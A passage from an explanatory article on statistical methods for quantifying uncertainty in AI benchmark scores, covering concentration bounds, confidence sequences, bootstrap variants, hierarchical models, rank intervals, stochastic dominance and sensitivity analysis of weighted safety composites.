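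To derive it, take any positive number h. A non-negative quantity with average A reaches a level c with probability at most A/c. Applying this to the exponential of h(S − E[S]) gives

P(S − E[S] ≥ t) ≤ e^(−ht) × E[e^(h(S − E[S]))]

Because the terms are independent, the average on the right is a product with one factor per term. TU Berlin's *Hoeffding's Inequality* states Hoeffding's lemma, which limits each factor to at most exp(h²(bᵢ − aᵢ)²/8). The lemma's proof uses the fact that an exponential curve lies below the line segment joining any two of its points. The whole bound is then exp(−ht + h²R/8), which is smallest at h = 4t/R, where it equals exp(−2t²/R). The same argument gives the same bound for deviations below the mean, so the bound for deviations in either direction is twice as large.

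In the five-test example, one item in a test with n items can change the composite by 1/(5n). The n items together add n/(25n²) = 1/(25n) to R, so

R = (1/400 + 1/200 + 1/800 + 1/40 + 1/300)/25 ≈ 0.00148

Setting the two-sided bound equal to 0.05 gives t = √(R × ln(40)/2) ≈ 0.052. The 95% interval runs from 0.788 to 0.892, compared with 0.816 to 0.864 from the normal formula.

The interval is wider partly because Hoeffding's inequality uses the largest variance a pass-or-fail item can have, which raises the standard error from 0.012 to 0.019. The interval also extends 2.72 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96. To narrow it to ± 0.024, the evaluators would need about 4.6 times as many items in every test.

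In return, coverage is at least 95% for any number of items, and each item can have its own pass probability. The method also handles clusters. If the 40 agent tasks come from four environments and the evaluators know nothing about how results within an environment depend on each other, they can treat each environment as one term, which widens the interval to ± 0.139.

### Bounds that use the observed variance

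Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, point out that Hoeffding's interval has the same width however little the scores vary. Bennett's inequality improves on it when the variance is known. If the evaluators knew the true variances in the five-test example, a version of Bennett's inequality for weighted items would give an interval of about ± 0.040.

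Maurer and Pontil replaced the unknown variance with the observed one. For n independent scores between 0 and 1 with sample variance V, their bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

true mean ≤ observed mean + √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

The last term pays for having to estimate the variance. It shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the square-root term, so it matters mostly on small tests. A two-sided 95% interval uses δ = 0.025 at each end, which gives these half-widths for single tests:

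| Test | Normal | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, 380 of 400 passed | 0.021 | 0.068 | 0.058 |
| Refusal, 3,800 of 4,000 passed | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.013 |
| Agent tasks, 36 of 40 passed | 0.093 | 0.215 | 0.404 |

For the five-test composite, the 40 agent tasks make the empirical Bernstein bound wider than Hoeffding's. For a single pass rate, the Clopper–Pearson interval is a better choice than either bound because it offers the same guarantee and is much narrower. The two bounds are more useful for graded scores, such as a rating from 0 to 1, and for weighted sums.

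### Intervals that allow testing to stop early

Evaluators often check results as they arrive and stop when the answer seems clear. Ordinary intervals don't account for this repeated checking. If an evaluator recalculates a 95% normal interval after each of ten equal batches, using all the results so far, the chance that at least one of the ten intervals misses the true value is about 19%, even when the errors are exactly normal.

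A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one computed after each item, with a stated probability that all of them contain the true mean. An evaluator can therefore stop at any point, for any reason, and report the current interval. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) constructs such sequences from imaginary bets.

For every candidate mean m between 0 and 1, a statistician starts a separate game with one unit of money. Before each item, the statistician chooses a bet λ. If the item's score is X, the money changes by a factor of

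1 + λ(X − m)

If m is the true mean, this factor averages 1 whatever the bet, so no strategy makes money on average. The chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1/20. If it reaches 20, the statistician rules out that m. The 95% confidence set contains the remaining candidates.

Suppose a model passes one agent task after another, and the statistician tests m = 0.90 with λ = 1. Each pass multiplies the money by 1.1, so 32 passes in a row rule out a true pass rate of 0.90. The largest λ that can't lead to debt is 1/0.90, which needs only 29 passes, the same number as the zero-failure formula. But a single failure would then lose all the money, while with λ = 1 it would leave a tenth.

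Good strategies adjust the bets to the results so far. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) describes the aim as growing the money as fast as possible when m is wrong. In Waudby-Smith and Ramdas' simulations, betting intervals were much narrower than Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein intervals, because the bets adapt to small variance and skewness.

The method needs each score to have the same expected value whatever the earlier results were. This condition is weaker than independence, but items from one template can violate it, because a failure on one makes a failure on the next more likely. When the target is performance on a fixed list of questions, a version for sampling without replacement avoids the problem with shared templates, as long as each question has one fixed score. The evaluator runs the list in random order and can stop partway.

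To get an interval for the composite score, an evaluator can run a 99% confidence sequence for each of the five tests, then average the five lower ends and the five upper ends separately. The chance that any of the five sequences ever excludes its test's true value is at most 5%, however the tests' errors are related. The resulting interval is wider than one designed for a single, fixed sample size.

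### Resampling within each test

*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) bootstraps each test separately and recomputes the composite from the resampled scores. This *stratified* resampling keeps each test's size and weight fixed.

In the five-test example, the middle 95% of the resampled composites runs from roughly 0.815 to 0.863. This interval is almost the same as the normal one, but its lower side is slightly longer because the agent score is skewed. Stratified resampling is more useful for aggregators that have no simple variance formula, or for estimating how often a model would rank first.

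Longjohn and colleagues treat each trained model as fixed, so their intervals don't include the variation that would come from retraining it. Resampling each test separately also ignores correlations between the errors of different tests.

### Hierarchical models across tests

Small tests give noisy scores, and a *hierarchical model* makes them less noisy by borrowing information from the other tests. Longjohn and colleagues assume that the number of items model i passes on test j is binomial with pass rate θᵢⱼ, and that

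θᵢⱼ follows a Beta(αᵢ, βᵢ) distribution

A model's pass rates on all tests share one Beta distribution, whose parameters α and β have priors of their own. The pass rates, α and β are estimated together. If the model's scores on the large tests are similar, the fitted Beta distribution is narrow and pulls a noisy score strongly towards the rest.

The five scores in the example are far apart, so the pull is weak. Estimating α and β directly from the scores gives a Beta distribution with the weight of about 15 imaginary tasks. It lowers the agent score from 0.900 to 0.884 and the composite from 0.840 to 0.837.

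Longjohn and colleagues illustrate the benefit of their hierarchical model with two invented AI models, A and B, and three tests. Both pass half the items on the two larger tests, which have 10,000 and 20,000 items. On the third, which has 200 items, A passes 100 and B passes 115. B is truly better, but only on this small test. The bootstrap interval for A's mean score minus B's runs from −0.059 to 0.010, which includes zero and so does not show which model is better. The hierarchical model's interval runs from −0.021 to −0.003, which favours B.

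This example is less convincing than it looks, because the priors already favour B. They amount to 4,000 imaginary items for each model on every test, with a pass rate of 50% for A and 52.5% for B. If both priors were centred on 50%, the interval would run from about −0.010 to 0.007 and include zero. An evaluator who uses strong priors should also show the result under other priors.

The model also assumes that the tests are *exchangeable*, meaning that, before seeing the results, the evaluator has no reason to expect a higher score on one test than on another. That is reasonable for ten question sets on similar topics but hard to defend for a mix of refusal tests and agent tasks, since an AI system's refusal record may be a poor guide to how it handles a file system. Borrowing could then hide a dangerous weakness by pulling one low score towards several high ones.

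### Losses that defeat the bootstrap

The bootstrap has problems with unobserved failures, few clusters and near ties, and it can also fail for means of heavy-tailed losses. Suppose a record contains 99 losses of $1 million and one of $500 million, for an average of about $6 million. A bootstrap sample omits the large loss 37% of the time, includes it once 37% of the time, and includes it at least twice 26% of the time. The resampled averages therefore cluster near $1 million, $6 million, $11 million and so on, and their spread depends almost entirely on that one loss.

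More data doesn't fix this if the variance is infinite. Athreya (1987), in *Bootstrap of the Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, proved that the bootstrap distribution of the suitably scaled mean stays random even in the limit, so two equally large records can produce different results. Hall (1990), in *Asymptotic Properties of the Bootstrap for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, showed that when the bootstrap fails to converge in this way, a small number of extreme values determine the result. *Necessary Conditions for the Bootstrap of the Mean* (1989) proves that even a very mild form of the method needs a finite variance to work with probability one.

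Statisticians can repair the bootstrap by drawing samples smaller than the original record. This *subsampling* gives much wider intervals than the ordinary bootstrap, according to *Wild Bootstrap of the Sample Mean in the Infinite Variance Case* (Cavaliere, Georgiev and Taylor, 2013). Hoeffding's inequality and betting methods work only if the losses have a cap. Without a cap or some other assumption about the tail, no method can guarantee an upper limit for the average loss, because a loss too rare to appear in the record could be large enough to push the average above any limit.

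### Comparing two models on the same items

When two models have answered the same items, an evaluator can subtract one model's score from the other's on each item and analyse the differences. A *sign-flip test* does not assume that these differences are normally distributed. If the models were interchangeable, each difference would be equally likely to have either sign, so a program flips the signs at random many times. The p-value is the share of flips that give an average difference at least as large as the observed one. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a software library that offers this test and a paired bootstrap interval. For up to 12 items, the library tries every pattern of signs.

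The sign-flip test and the paired bootstrap can disagree. Suppose one model passes 36 of 40 agent tasks and another passes all 40 of the same tasks. The models differ on only four tasks, and all four favour the second model. Four signs can form 16 patterns, and all four signs match in two of them, so the sign-flip test gives a p-value of 2/16, or 0.125, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. The paired bootstrap gives a 95% interval of 0.025 to 0.200 for the difference in pass rates, which excludes zero.

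*The Organization of Inference* (2026) reports a milder case from its own experiments. The bootstrap interval for one effect excluded zero (−0.158 to −0.008), but the sign-flip test gave a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The sign-flip test is safer with few items because its error rate doesn't depend on a large sample.

If the model attempts each task several times, the attempts at a task must stay together during resampling. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a software engineering benchmark for agents that operate a computer, compares GPT-6-Astra with two other models by resampling whole tasks, each with the results of all three models on all three attempts. Another analysis tests how much the results depend on the mix of task families and source games.

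### Confidence intervals for ranks

A leaderboard makes many comparisons at once, so some gaps will look significant by chance. With nine models, which form 36 pairs, *Holm's correction* multiplies the smallest p-value by 36, the next smallest by 35 and so on. This limits the chance of even one false finding. Chandrahas applied it to nine models' published accuracies on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were not significant. One was the 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which would have had a p-value of about 0.03 without the correction.

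The results for individual questions were not public, so Chandrahas had to compare the models as if they had answered separate sets of questions. A paired analysis would probably find more of the gaps significant.

*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) turns such tests into an interval for each model's rank. The best rank a model could have is one more than the number of models significantly better than it. The worst is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse. If three of 15 models are significantly better than a model and nine are significantly worse, its rank lies between 4 and 6.

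The width of these intervals depends on what the analyst treats as one observation. Neuhof and Benjamini used results for 15 models on MMLU's 57 subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 versions of the prompt. The ranks looked certain when every answer counted as a separate observation, and almost certain when each prompt version counted as one. When each subject's average counted as one observation, the intervals overlapped, and three models could have held fourth place. The models' order therefore depends much more on the subject than on the wording of the prompt.

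Treating subjects as observations lets an evaluator assess whether a ranking extends to subjects outside the test. Neuhof and Benjamini's main analysis uses a paired t-test, which assumes that average differences are roughly normal, but they mention bootstrap and permutation tests as replacements. They also suggest ignoring differences below a set margin, such as two percentage points, because a large test can detect differences too small to matter.

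### Comparing whole distributions

Two models can have the same average score while one has much worse failures. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) compares the whole distribution of scores instead. It uses a copula to put several metrics, such as toxicity and instruction-following, on a common scale, then combines them into one number for each answer, called a *metrics portfolio*. Higher numbers are better.

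A model has *first-order stochastic dominance* over another if its score is at least as high at every percentile. It has *second-order dominance* if, for every percentage p, the average score of its worst p% of answers is at least as high as the other model's. Anyone who prefers higher scores and dislikes risk would choose a model with second-order dominance over the other. This comparison is closely related to expected shortfall, which also averages the worst outcomes.

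Suppose every answer from model A scores 0.8, while four-fifths of model B's answers score 1 and the rest score 0. Both models average 0.8. A has second-order dominance over B because, whatever share of the worst answers is averaged, A's average is 0.8 and B's is never higher. A doesn't have first-order dominance, because B's best answers score higher than A's.

If B's average rose to 0.81, neither model would dominate, although B would still fail completely on almost a fifth of its answers. Often neither of two real models dominates the other, so Nitsure and colleagues measure how far each model is from dominating the others and rank the models by that. On 5,000 prompts with eight metrics, Flan-T5 came close to last in their rankings but sixth by mean win rate, which ignores how badly a model fails.

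This method still relies partly on the normal distribution. Its tests for whether one model ranks above another use central limit theorems, with variances estimated by a bootstrap. The tests also assume that scores have a smooth density, which excludes pass-or-fail results. The method would add nothing for such results anyway, because the pass rate already determines their whole distribution.

### The composite in the Beam report

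Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how a developer combines tests in practice. Beam is an open-weight language model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. During development, the company compared versions of the model with a composite that included safety among its categories. It first rescaled each benchmark score s with two reference scores:

z = (s − lower reference)/(upper reference − lower reference)

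The lower reference comes from a model that Beam should at least match, and the upper one from a stronger model that is the target. The company averaged the rescaled scores within each category, then averaged the categories. A benchmark in a category with two benchmarks therefore counts five times as much as one in a category with ten.

To compare two versions, Reflection AI resampled tasks 10,000 times, keeping both versions' results and all repeated attempts on a task together. It recomputed the composites each time and used the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. Reflection AI acknowledges that this interval omits variation from training, systematic grading errors and uncertainty in the reference scores.

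The reference scores can strongly affect a benchmark's weight. If they are 0.70 and 0.75 on one benchmark and 0.40 and 0.80 on another, a one-percentage-point gain counts eight times as much on the first. A small error in measuring the first pair would change that benchmark's weight considerably. Reflection AI also raised the upper references as stronger models appeared, so composites from different stages of development aren't directly comparable.

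The company used the composite both to compare versions and as a target to improve, which adds another source of error. If a developer measures 20 equally good versions with independent errors and a standard error of 0.012, the highest score will be about 0.02 too high on average. Testing the chosen version on fresh items would remove this bias. *Large-scale Model Merging via Recovery-aware Task Weighting* (2026), which also uses a paired bootstrap within tasks, notes that its intervals don't account for model selection.

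### Weights, scales and the choice of tests

No sampling interval includes the uncertainty that comes from how evaluators build the composite. To show it, they can recalculate the composite under every reasonable set of choices and report the range. This is a *sensitivity analysis*. For the invented model it gives:

| Change to the composite | Result |
|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 0.840 |
| Each weight anywhere from 10% to 30% | 0.805 to 0.875 |
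| All possible weights equally likely, middle 95% | 0.766 to 0.903 |
| One test left out | 0.813 to 0.875 |
| Truthfulness rescaled so that guessing scores 0 | 0.780 |

The last row assumes that guessing would earn 0.50 on the truthfulness test, so a score of 0.70 becomes 0.40. Even the moderate changes in weights move the composite by up to 0.035. The composite falls below the developer's threshold of 0.82 for about 27% of all possible sets of weights. That figure isn't the probability that the model is unsafe, because the weights are choices and no set of them is the true one.

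The choice of weights can also decide which model scores higher. The invented model's rival, B, was worse by 0.02 on each of refusal, jailbreak resistance and truthfulness, but better by 0.04 on agent tasks and 0.05 on benign requests. With equal weights, B leads by 0.006. The invented model leads if agent tasks and benign requests are weighted equally and together get less than about 31% of the total weight. If the two models had taken separate tests of the original sizes, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.017, so B's lead would also be well within sampling error.

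Longjohn and colleagues plot such results on a triangle. Each point is one way of dividing the weight among three categories, and its colour shows which model does best. Grey areas mark weights where the top two models are too close to separate. They applied this to 16 models on VTAB, a benchmark of 19 image tasks, using simulated results that matched the published accuracies. The model ranked sixth overall came first when tasks about scene structure had most of the weight.

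Changing the scale on VTAB also reversed the order of the top two models. The first averaged 68.0 and the second 67.6 on the original scale, but the first averaged 88.4 and the second 89.5 when each task was rescaled by its lowest and highest resampled scores. The direct comparison between them was inconclusive on both scales.

The choice of tests can matter just as much. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) resampled whole tasks to see how often each model would rank first. TGTree ranked first in 52% of the resamples and Pause-2 in 42%. Without the question-answering task BoolQ, TGTree's share fell to 27% and Pause-2's rose to 67%.

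### Which method fits which situation

| Situation | Suitable method | Main assumption or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of independent items per test, with many passes and failures | Normal formula or stratified bootstrap | Coverage is only approximate |
| A small test, or one without failures | Beta posteriors combined by simulation | The priors affect the result |
| Guaranteed coverage with few items | Hoeffding's inequality | Independent, bounded terms; wide intervals |
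| Graded scores with little variation and many items | Empirical Bernstein or betting intervals | Bounded scores; the Bernstein bound is poor on small tests |
| Testing may stop early | Confidence sequence | Wider than an interval for a fixed sample size |
| Many small tests of similar behaviour | Hierarchical model | Tests must be exchangeable |
| Items that share templates or repositories | Resampling of whole clusters | Needs more than a handful of clusters |
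| Two models on the same items | Sign-flip test and paired bootstrap | Related items and attempts must stay together |
| Many models on a leaderboard | Rank intervals with Holm's correction | The analyst must decide what counts as one observation |
| Graded answers where the worst ones matter most | Second-order stochastic dominance | Some models remain unranked; the significance tests need large samples |
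| Disagreement about weights, scales or tests | Sensitivity analysis, reported next to the sampling interval | Gives a range without a probability |
| Losses that may have infinite variance | Results under several tail models | The tail is an assumption; the ordinary bootstrap is unreliable |
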